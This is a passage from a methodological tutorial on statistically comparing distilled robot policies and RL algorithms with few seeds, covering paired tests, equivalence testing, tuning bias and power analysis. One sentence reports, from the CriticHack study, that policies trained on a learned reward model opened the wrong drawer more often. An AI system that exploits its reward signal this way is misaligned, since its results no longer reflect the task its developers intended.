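Students A and B learned from the same frozen teacher in every run, so the teacher can't explain why their scores rise and fall together. Their correlation of 0.96 would have to come from the seed alone, which is optimistic for two different designs. Sharma found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99, but the two versions in that comparison used the same learning algorithm and differed in only one policy instrument.

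Giving two runs the same seed number doesn't guarantee that they share any randomness. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, the guide by Patterson and colleagues, describes two runs that use the same global seed but networks of different sizes. The larger network needs more random numbers for its initial weights, so the runs are at different points in the random sequence when the simulator picks a starting position. Using separate random number generators for the environment and the network fixes this.

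Runs that share a seed number but no actual randomness still form valid pairs if the matching was fixed beforehand. Sharma says that pairing them does no harm, which is true of the variance but not quite of the interval. With five runs per student and equal spreads, the multiplier is 2.31 for an unpaired interval and 2.78 for a paired one, so pairing tends to narrow the interval only if the correlation exceeds about 0.3. A negative correlation tends to widen the paired interval further.

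Researchers disagree about whether pairing should be the default. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends drawing a new seed for each pair of runs and using it for both algorithms. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) assumes that runs of different algorithms are not paired. The case for pairing is stronger when the students have the same teacher, because the shared parts of the pipeline are easy to identify and control.

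### Tests that don't assume a bell curve

The paired interval assumes that the differences are roughly normal, which five numbers can't confirm. The sign-flip test avoids this assumption. If A and B were equally good, which of them came out ahead in a given pair would be a coin toss, so each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test goes through every combination:

1. Take the five differences and list all $2^5=32$ ways of giving each a plus or a minus sign.
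2. Calculate the mean for each of the 32 versions.
3. Count the versions whose mean is at least as far from zero as the real one, and divide by 32.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a lead at least this large in either direction if the students were equal. A won all five pairs, so only the all-plus and all-minus sign assignments give a lead this large, and p is 2/32 = 0.0625. It would be 0.0625 even if A had won every pair by 10 points. With five pairs, this test cannot reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, while six straight wins would give 0.031. The paired t-test gives 0.011 for the same five differences, and its lower p-value comes entirely from assuming that the differences are normally distributed.

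The exact permutation test is the equivalent for unpaired runs. There are 252 ways to split ten scores into two groups of five. For A and B, 24 of these splits produce a gap of at least 1.1 points, so p is 0.095, close to the 0.10 from Welch's test.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, used this test on a robot arm that learned to open a drawer. They trained five policies on the score of a learned reward model and five on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. The policies trained on the reward model opened the wrong drawer more often, by 9.2 percentage points (p = 0.008). That p-value is 2/252, the smallest possible, so every run in one group had a larger increase in wrong-drawer openings than every run in the other. The intervals were partly paired, because they resampled the training runs separately for each reward but used the same resampled test episodes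 for both.

Resampling is riskier with so few runs. A bootstrap of the five differences between A and B gives an interval of about 0.7 to 1.5, noticeably narrower than the t-interval. Colas and colleagues simulated thousands of comparisons and found that bootstrap tests often gave false positives when the algorithms were equal, so they advise against using these tests with fewer than 50 runs. They also warn against permutation tests with fewer than 10 runs, but their version draws relabellings at random. An exact test that counts every relabelling doesn't produce too many false positives if the two groups come from the same distribution.

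| Method | Uses the pairs | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch | No | −0.3 to 2.5 | 0.10 |
| Exact permutation test | No | | 0.095 |
| Paired t | Yes | 0.4 to 1.8 | 0.011 |
| Sign-flip test | Yes | | 0.0625 |
| Bootstrap of the differences | Yes | 0.7 to 1.5 | |

Running all five tests and reporting the most flattering result would mislead readers, so a team has to choose its test before seeing the scores. For unpaired runs, Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test because it was among the least sensitive to broken assumptions. It still produced false positives in about 10% of comparisons when one distribution was skewed, and they suggest a significance threshold of 0.01 in doubtful cases.

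### A distillation study done this way

Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, compared distilled robot policies to find out how complicated a policy's memory needs to be. In their task, a simulated arm defends its goal in air hockey against a single puck. After 100 milliseconds, the arm loses sight of the puck for up to 400 milliseconds and must work out from memory where the puck is going.

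The teacher is a DreamerV3 agent, which learns a model of its environment and uses that model to act. It receives the same 19 sensor values as the students, so it has no privileged information. Fan and Obst froze the teacher and distilled seven families of students from it. One family had no memory, one saw the last ten puck observations, and one used a GRU, a standard network with a nonlinear memory. The other four had a linear memory with a nonlinear correction of rank 0, 1, 2 or 4, where rank 0 is purely linear. They trained each family with the same five seeds, for a total of 35 final students.

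Before the comparison, Fan and Obst measured how far a policy could improve on doing nothing. Out of 216 calibration shots, a motionless arm let in 208 and an arm parked in the centre let in 209. A privileged controller that knew the puck's true position and speed saved 214, so nearly perfect play is possible. The task also tests memory, since erasing the teacher's memory when the puck vanished cut its save rate from 96.0% to 50.2%.

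The final test used 225 shots that no student had seen, and Fan and Obst opened this set only after freezing all the students and analyses. Of these shots, 180 form 90 matched pairs. The two pucks in a pair reach almost the same point when tracking stops but then head for opposite sides of the goal, so a student without memory can't tell them apart.

Five students playing 225 shots give 1,125 results for each family, but the same five networks play every shot, and the same shots face every network. Fan and Obst's hierarchical paired bootstrap respects both facts:

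1. Draw five training seeds at random from the five, with replacement, and use the same draw for both families.
2. Draw test shots with replacement, keeping the two shots of a matched pair together, and again use the same draw for both families.
3. Calculate each family's save rate on the drawn seeds and shots, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

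These are the results with the puck hidden for 400 milliseconds:

| Comparison | Save rates | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear memory vs no memory | 98.3% vs 44.4% | 54.0 (42.4 to 64.4) |
| Linear memory vs last ten observations | 98.3% vs 86.0% | 12.4 (6.4 to 19.3) |
| Linear memory vs GRU | 98.3% vs 97.8% | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.5) |

The linear student performed about as well as the GRU despite having 88% fewer parameters in its memory. The difference of half a percentage point between them amounts to about six saves out of 1,125.

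The intervals leave out some sources of variation. All students share one teacher, as Fan and Obst acknowledge. The five final students of a family also share one pool of training data, collected by five earlier students of that family. If that pool happened to be unusually good, all five final students benefited, and the bootstrap intervals don't reflect this. The intervals are probably also somewhat too narrow because the bootstrap resamples only five seeds.

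### Why a missing difference is not equivalence

The data in the last row of that table are compatible with the two students performing equally well, but also with the linear student being 2.5 points better or 1.2 points worse. Fan and Obst say that they did not test for equivalence, and two further results show why this matters.

Fan and Obst later added random errors of 5 millimetres to the puck positions and tested the same students on 225 new shots without retraining. With the puck also hidden for 400 milliseconds, the linear student saved 98.5% and the GRU 92.9%, a difference of 5.6 points (2.8 to 9.0), although the two had been indistinguishable under perfect sensing. With noise but no hidden phase, however, a student with a rank-4 correction saved more of the unmatched shots than the linear one. Fan and Obst designed this experiment after seeing the main results, but they fixed the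 conditions and the analysis before running it.

The main test was also too easy to tell good students apart. All four students with linear-type memories saved every one of the 180 matched shots, so only the other 45 could show a difference between them. On those 45 shots, with the puck hidden for 500 milliseconds, the linear student saved 71.1% and the GRU 73.8%, a difference of −2.7 points (interval −15.6 to 10.7). Fan and Obst chose this subset after seeing the results, and it is too small to show whether either student is better. The teacher saved 82.2%, so both students had room to improve.

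To show that two students are equivalent, researchers first have to state an equivalence margin $\delta$, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The test then turns the usual logic around. It starts from the assumption that the students differ by more than $\delta$ and rejects it only if

$$\frac{d+\delta}{\text{SE}}>t_{0.95}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\delta-d}{\text{SE}}>t_{0.95}$$

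where $d$ is the measured difference and SE its standard error. The first condition rules out that one student is worse by more than $\delta$, and the second that it is better by more than $\delta$. Both hold at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each side has its own 5% test.

Suppose a team decides that a difference of up to 2 points doesn't matter for the invented robot. The paired 90% interval for A minus B is 0.6 to 1.6, which is inside that margin, so A is equivalent to B even though it is also significantly better. The unpaired 90% interval runs from just above 0 to 2.2, past the margin, and the unpaired 95% interval includes zero, so an unpaired analysis of the same ten scores establishes neither equivalence nor a difference.

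For the linear student and the GRU, a margin of 3 points set in advance would have been wide enough, since even the 95% interval lies within it. A margin of 2 points probably would not have been. But the linear student lets in 1.7% of shots, so a student three points worse would let in 4.7%, almost three times as many. When success rates are close to 100%, it is better to choose the margin based on failure rates.

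*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that has to discover a hidden rule that changes how its environment behaves with an agent that knows the rule from the start. Each was trained with 50 matched seeds. In a task where an episode can earn at most 100 points, the difference in final reward was −0.1, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.1. This interval is narrow enough to support a strong claim, since it falls well within a margin of one point.

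An equivalence result applies only to the conditions tested. Almost any two students will look equivalent on a test that every student passes, so a claim of equivalence needs support from a harder condition, such as the 5-millimetre noise.

### Unequal tuning

An interval for the difference allows for random variation between runs, but not for one student having been treated better than the other. The most common unfair advantage is extra tuning. Suppose A's designers try 20 settings of the learning rate and loss weights, all equally good, and run each once. A's standard deviation is 0.6, so the best of the 20 runs will on average score about 1.1 points above the true mean, which is as large as A's whole lead over B.

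If a team chooses the best-scoring setting and reports the same scores it used to choose it, those scores will tend to be too high. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* calls this maximisation bias and recommends at least a two-stage procedure. The team chooses the setting with one group of seeds, trains that setting again with new seeds, and reports only the new scores. These are an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting, but they may still understate what the method could achieve, since noise in the first stage can lead the team to choose the wrong setting.

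Both students should also get the same number of tuning attempts. If A has one setting to tune and B has two, trying six values for A's setting is equivalent to trying a three-by-two grid for B's. In the guide's example, DQN ran on a simulated moon landing with settings tuned for a different task and looked far worse than a supposedly new rival, but it improved greatly after retuning. A team can guard against its own bias by giving its method a disadvantage, such as a smaller network. If the method still wins, its true lead is probably larger than the measured one.

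Fan and Obst trained every family with the same recipe and tuned none individually. This treats the families equally, but one recipe can still suit some better than others. Their pilot runs used a student with a rank-2 correction, so the GRU might have gained more from its own tuning.

### Choosing checkpoints and seeds on the test data

Choosing a student's best checkpoint by its test score inflates that score. The CURL paper's rule of reporting the highest of ten evaluations had this effect. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each plays 100 test episodes, with a standard deviation of 3 points between episodes, the best of them will look about 0.5 points better than it is. A student with more checkpoints will have its score inflated more.

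Choosing a checkpoint using other data avoids the problem. Fan and Obst picked each checkpoint by how closely its actions matched the teacher's on separate validation data. Luo and colleagues decided in advance to report the policy after 40 training iterations for every run, although they also tested earlier checkpoints.

Dropping bad seeds is worse because it inflates a design's mean. If B's designers reported only its best three runs, its mean would rise from 24.6 to 25.3 and A's lead would shrink from 1.1 points to 0.4. *How Many Random Seeds?* notes that some papers average only their best runs. A team that plans to train five students and deploy the best should pick the best of five from each design and test those two on new episodes.

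### Unequal help from the teacher

Distilled students can also differ in how much training they get from the teacher. With the puck always visible, Fan and Obst's rank-2 pilot student saved 67.1% of shots after learning only from recordings of the teacher. A student of the same design and seed saved 98.7% after one round of DAgger. If one student gets an extra round of labels, the difference in scores could easily come from that round instead of the design.

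Fan and Obst gave every family the same schedule, with 4,000 episodes from each of five early students. The same number of episodes can produce different numbers of labels, because episodes end sooner for some students than for others, so they report the number of labels separately. The difference could be much larger for walking robots. If B's early students fell after five seconds of a 20-second episode and A's never fell, B would get a quarter as many labels as A from the same number of episodes.

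### Many comparisons

Even a correct test sometimes shows a difference where none exists. *How Many Random Seeds?* compares two algorithms that perform the same on HalfCheetah, using five seeds each. Welch's test still gives p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference runs from 259 to 1,564 points. With a threshold of 0.05, this error occurs in about one in 20 comparisons of equal algorithms.

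Seven families of students make 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good, a researcher who tested every pair at the 0.05 level would expect about one pair to differ significantly by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which is simple and strict, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0024 here. If A's designers had compared it with five other students, the threshold would be 0.01, and the paired p-value of 0.011 would be slightly too high to count as significant.

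Fan and Obst did not correct their noise-test intervals for multiple comparisons, and they warn that the intervals don't establish a general ranking. The 5.6-point difference under noise would probably remain significant after a correction, since its interval is far from zero. The rank-4 student's advantage on visible but noisy shots is less certain, because its interval of 0.9 to 8.4 points comes close to zero and is one of many they calculated.

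The easiest way to keep the significance threshold from becoming too strict is to make fewer comparisons. A study that proposes one new student can choose its main comparison and test condition in advance, test that single difference at 0.05, and report all other comparisons as exploratory.

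## What can three to five seeds establish?

Student A's lead of 1.1 points was not significant in an unpaired Welch's test. Either the students are equally good, or five runs each are too few to show that A is better. With five runs each, the test's statistical power, meaning its probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists, is only about 40% for a true lead of 1.1 points.

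### How many runs a difference needs

Suppose that both students' seed scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and that the true difference between their means is $\Delta$. With $n$ runs each, the standard error of the measured difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level is significant when the measured difference exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of studies, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Solving for $n$ gives the number of runs for each student:

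$$n=2\,(z_{0.975}+z_{0.8})^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2\approx15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $z_{0.975}=1.96$ and $z_{0.8}=0.84$. The variances of A and B average 0.79, so $\sigma$ is about 0.89 points. Detecting a difference of 1.1 points takes 11 runs of each student. If the true difference is half as large, it takes 41, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

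The formula treats $\sigma$ as known, although the study has to estimate it. Correcting for this adds about one run per student to the 11 but makes a big difference in very small studies. The table uses the t-distribution, which includes this correction. The last column gives the smallest p-value the exact permutation test can produce.

| Runs of each student | Difference detected with 80% power, in standard deviations | The same for the walking task, in points | Smallest two-sided p-value |
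|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.00001 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.8 | below 0.00001 |

When two students have three runs each, their six scores can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. In two of these splits, every score in one group is higher than every score in the other. The two-sided p-value from a permutation test therefore can't go below 2/20, or 0.1, however large the difference between the students. With four runs each, the minimum is 2/70, or 0.029. A t-test can give a smaller p-value, but only by assuming normally distributed scores.

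Low power also tends to inflate the leads that reach significance. With the spreads of A and B and five runs each, A's measured lead must be at least about 1.4 points to pass Welch's test, so if the true lead is 1.1, a typical significant result overstates it by a quarter or more. The direction of the measured lead is more reliable than its size. B's five-run mean would be higher only about 2% of the time if A's true lead is 1.1 points, and 16% of the time if it is 0.55.

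Pairing runs by seed can greatly reduce the number of seeds needed. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.55, about five pairs are enough to detect a lead of 1.1 points.

### What zero failures prove

A design whose students have all learned to walk may still fail sometimes. If each training run fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still gives the observed clean record a 5% chance is

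$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Five good runs can't rule out that a design fails almost half the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 runs without a failure.

Some papers report two-sided intervals, which are a little wider. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), in which language-model agents set up the training of robot policies, repeats the whole process ten times for each method and task. It lists the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, for every possible number of successes. Ten successes in ten trials give a range of 72% to 100%, and seven give 40% to 89%. These two results are hard to separate, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.21. With 50 training seeds, as in the hidden-rule study by Corazza and colleagues,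 the interval for a perfect score still starts at 92.9%.

Seeing a failure is more informative than seeing none. If one student in five collapses, we know that the training can collapse, however many other runs succeed. The failure rate is still very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 72%.

### What happened when researchers checked

*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) trained two algorithms many times, changing only the random seed, and averaged each algorithm's runs in two random groups of five. On HalfCheetah, the two average learning curves for the same algorithm could look as if they came from different algorithms. The paper also notes that several public codebases contained tools for finding the best random seed.

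In the better-known demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO, a standard algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. A t-test comparing the groups gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. That p-value exaggerates the problem somewhat because the test used entire learning curves, and neighbouring points in a run are far from independent. With one score per run, an exact test of five runs against five can't give a p-value below 0.008. There are also 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and in some of them the groups will look very different by chance. Still, nobody who saw only the two curves would have guessed that they came from one algorithm. Henderson and colleagues also used five runs in most of their experiments. They declined to recommend a specific number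 and suggested power analysis instead.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two groups of five from 42 runs of a single algorithm. A bootstrap test falsely detected a difference between the groups about 10% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Welch's test did so only slightly more than 5% of the time.

Colas and colleagues also showed the opposite error, missing a real difference. Two variants of the algorithm DDPG with different exploration methods averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points on HalfCheetah over five runs each, and Welch's test gave p = 0.10. They calculated that five runs had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size, and that ten would reduce this to 19%. The 51% applies to a one-sided test, which assumes that the researchers know in advance which variant should win. A two-sided test with five runs would miss the difference nearly two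 times in three. With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the p-value was 0.0037.

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) reports the same experience with a newer method. On one task where results varied widely between seeds, a comparison with five seeds found no significant difference between the paper's method and its four baselines. Simulations based on the spread of those seeds showed that five were too few to detect a difference reliably. If the baselines' worst-case errors were 1.5 times the method's, the test would detect the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. With fifteen seeds, the method beat every baseline at p < 0.002.

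Power calculations depend on an estimate of $\sigma$, and a small pilot study often underestimates it. In an example by Colas and colleagues, a study that needs 17 runs per algorithm would plan for only 7 if its five-run pilot underestimated $\sigma$ by 40%. They therefore recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, while *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten. Neither is much help to a team that hoped to train only 11 students of each design. Such a team can avoid a larger pilot by planning with a pessimistic value of $\sigma$. For A and B, the upper end of a one-sided 80% interval for $\sigma$ is about 1.3 times the estimate, which raises the requirement from 11 runs each to 18.

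### Why the recommended numbers differ

Published recommendations for the number of runs range from five to thousands.

Jordan and colleagues are at the high end, advising against trusting bootstrap intervals from fewer than 100 runs per task. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks to get nearly exact average scores. They then drew 1,000 small studies from these runs, calculated 95% bootstrap intervals for each algorithm's aggregate score, and checked how often the intervals were wrong. The number of runs needed for reliable intervals depended on how the benchmark weighted the tasks and the baselines used for normalising. About 10 runs per task were enough under one weighting, but only because the intervals were then too wide to separate the algorithms. Other weightings needed 50 to 100. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or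 thousands of runs if the top algorithms were close.

In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe robot learning, the average half-width of the 95% interval fell from about 90% of the mean at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. *CRAX* reports little gain beyond five seeds on most tasks, but uses ten for its main results. At ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on the two easiest tasks and about 30% on the three hardest.

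The steep early drop comes partly from how the interval is calculated. Even if the spread between runs stays the same, a t-interval for five runs is half as wide as one for three, because both the multiplier and the standard error shrink. Five seeds may still be too few to separate two algorithms, even though the curve flattens there. If these are t-intervals, a half-width of 22% at five seeds implies a standard deviation of about 18% of the mean, so two algorithms would have to differ by about 36% of their score for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten seeds, the detectable difference would be about 9% on the easiest tasks and 56% on the hardest.

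| Source | Question | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| *CRAX* | When do further runs stop narrowing one algorithm's interval much? | 5 |
| Colas and colleagues | How many runs reveal a gap of 1,382 points between two DDPG variants? | 10 |
| Reveron-Fonseca | How many seed-matched pairs reveal a 10-point gap in success rate? | about 10 |
| Jordan and colleagues | When do the bootstrap intervals of eight algorithms over 14 tasks become reliable? | about 100 |
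| Jordan and colleagues | Which of several similar algorithms is best? | hundreds to thousands |

These numbers are compatible because estimating one mean roughly is much easier than ranking eight algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues show that a benchmark with dozens of tasks can use fewer runs per task if it reports only an aggregate. For a comparison of two students on one task, the studies by Colas and colleagues and by Reveron-Fonseca are the closest match. Their figure of about ten runs also depends on the size of the gap and the spread between runs, so a team should calculate its own number.

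### Large effects and small ones

Five runs are enough to show a very large difference. In the experiments by Henderson and colleagues, TRPO averaged 214 points on a simulated swimming task, with a 95% interval of 141 to 287, while DDPG averaged 31, with an interval of 21 to 46. Any sensible test would detect a difference that large. In Fan and Obst's air-hockey study, the advantage of memory was also obvious from five students of each kind, with a save rate of 98.3% for those with memory and 44.4% for those without.

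On a simulated walking task in the same study, Henderson and colleagues measured an average of 2,285 points for the algorithm ACKTR and 1,582 for DDPG. Despite ACKTR's 44% lead, five runs could not show which algorithm was better. The t-test gave p = 0.33, and the interval for the lead ran from −81% to 112%.

Even when a few runs correctly show a large effect, they don't show its cause. Reveron-Fonseca began with a three-seed pilot in which the agents with memory beat those without by 17 to 42 percentage points on every seed. The full study with 30 seeds confirmed a gap of 25 points. But agents with memory can also count the steps of an episode, which is useful when the episode ends after 32 steps and the reward falls with time. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a network without memory the current step number and made it as large as the network with memory, it scored within 3.3 points of that network.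 More seeds would have made the original gap look more certain, but they would not have revealed this. For distilled students, extra labels or a larger network could easily account for a gap in the same way.

Showing that two students are equally good is harder than showing that one is better. If A and B were truly equal, with the same spread as before, the team would need about 14 runs of each to have an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within a margin of 1 point. With five runs each, the smallest margin it could use and keep that 80% chance is about 1.8 points, which is larger than A's measured lead over B.

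With a single frozen teacher, even 41 students of each design could not show whether A would beat B under a different teacher.

### Tests on a real robot

Tests on real hardware often use only one trained policy per method. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on rewards from a model that estimates the robot's progress from video, using three seeds for each simulated task and one for the real robot. One successful run on hardware is good evidence that a method can work there, but gives almost no information about how often it works.

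Testing a single policy many times doesn't solve this. Suppose a team trains one student of each design and measures their true scores perfectly. If seed scores are normal, with the means and spreads estimated for A and B, the B student would be better than the A student about 19% of the time, even though design A is better on average. If the two designs were equally good, the two students would still differ by about a point, so a long enough test would nearly always find a significant difference, which could be mistaken for a difference between the designs.

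A team choosing between two finished networks only needs to know how many trials to run. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, say that robot manipulation studies often run only 10 to 60. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy. At two minutes per trial, testing both policies takes almost 24 hours. Even 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the true success rate is at least 83.2%. These figures assume independent trials, but trials that use the same robot, operator and room may share the same problems.

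Simulated tests of fixed policies have the same problem if they use few episodes. *RoboLab* (2026) runs ten episodes per task, so the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 episodes per task to compare policies whose success rates differ by less than 10 points.

Snyder and colleagues developed a method called N-SCORE that lets the experimenter stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It needs a score between 0 and 1 for every trial, such as the share of the task completed:

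1. Start with an evidence value of 1.
2. Run one trial of the new policy and one of the old, and subtract the old score $r_0$ from the new score $r_1$.
3. Multiply the evidence by $1+\xi(r_1-r_0)$, where $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method chooses from earlier trials only.
4. Stop and conclude that the new policy is better if the evidence reaches 20. Otherwise go back to step 2 until the trials run out.

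If the new policy is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The experimenter can therefore check after every trial without raising the false positive rate above 5%. With a standard test, checking at 5, 10 and 15 runs and stopping at the first significant result raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 11%.

Suppose that A's robot always completes 90% of an obstacle course and B's always completes 50%. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, each pair of trials multiplies the evidence by 1.2, so the evidence passes 20 after 17 pairs. If the experimenter records only whether each robot finished, both score 0 every time and the evidence never changes.

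On more than 4,500 hardware trials and 2,000 simulated ones from existing datasets, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential test for success or failure. A typical comparison will probably save less.

N-SCORE is less suited to small differences in episode reward. If A beat B by exactly 1.1 of 30 points in every pair, it would take at least 84 pairs for the evidence to reach 20, even with $\xi$ at its maximum of 1. N-SCORE also requires scores with true upper and lower limits. The floor-subtracted score doesn't meet this requirement without further scaling, since a robot can do worse than standing still.

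*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, lists other ways to reduce the number of trials. Researchers can start both policies from the same positions and analyse the results as matched pairs. Detecting a 20-point difference in success rate then takes 57 pairs, though the number depends on how often one policy succeeds where the other fails. Researchers can also run the same trials in simulation and use the real trials to correct the simulator's bias. This cuts the number of hardware trials by up to a quarter if the simulated and real results agree closely, but does not reduce it if they are unrelated.

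### When runs are costly

Training runs are often short enough to allow more than the usual three or five seeds, at least for walking robots in simulation. The platform-climbing study *PROOF* took about four and a half hours in total to train a teacher and a student on one graphics card. At that rate, training 11 teachers and two students per teacher, one of each design, would take at most 99 hours, or about four days. A single run on one of the *CRAX* tasks took 13 minutes.

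Policies that learn from camera images or on real robots can cost far more to train. A team training them can spend its runs on one main comparison rather than many baselines, and match the runs by teacher and seed. It should fix the number of runs beforehand or use a sequential test, since adding seeds until the result is significant produces false positives. It can calculate the smallest difference it could reliably detect with its budget. If that is 1.8 points and a difference of 1 point would matter, the study has too few runs to answer its question, however carefully the team analyses the results.

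Another option is to run experiments on how a method works. Jordan and colleagues argue that these often need less computation than benchmarks, and that benchmarks show which algorithm did better but not why. In their survey of 144 reinforcement learning papers from one 2022 conference, 91% compared performance on benchmarks and only 35% included this kind of experiment. For methods that a team can run only once, they suggest freezing the learner partway through training, changing one component, training it briefly, measuring the effect, and then resetting it to the saved state.

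This would be easy to apply to distillation. A team could save student A halfway through training and continue from that point twice, once with the ordinary squared error and once with a new loss, using the same teacher and simulated terrain. Repeating this at ten points during training would give ten comparisons for a small part of the compute of ten full runs. They would show whether the new loss helps this student over the next few thousand steps, but that may not lead to a better student at the end of training. All ten would also come from one run, so they can't replace ten seeds.
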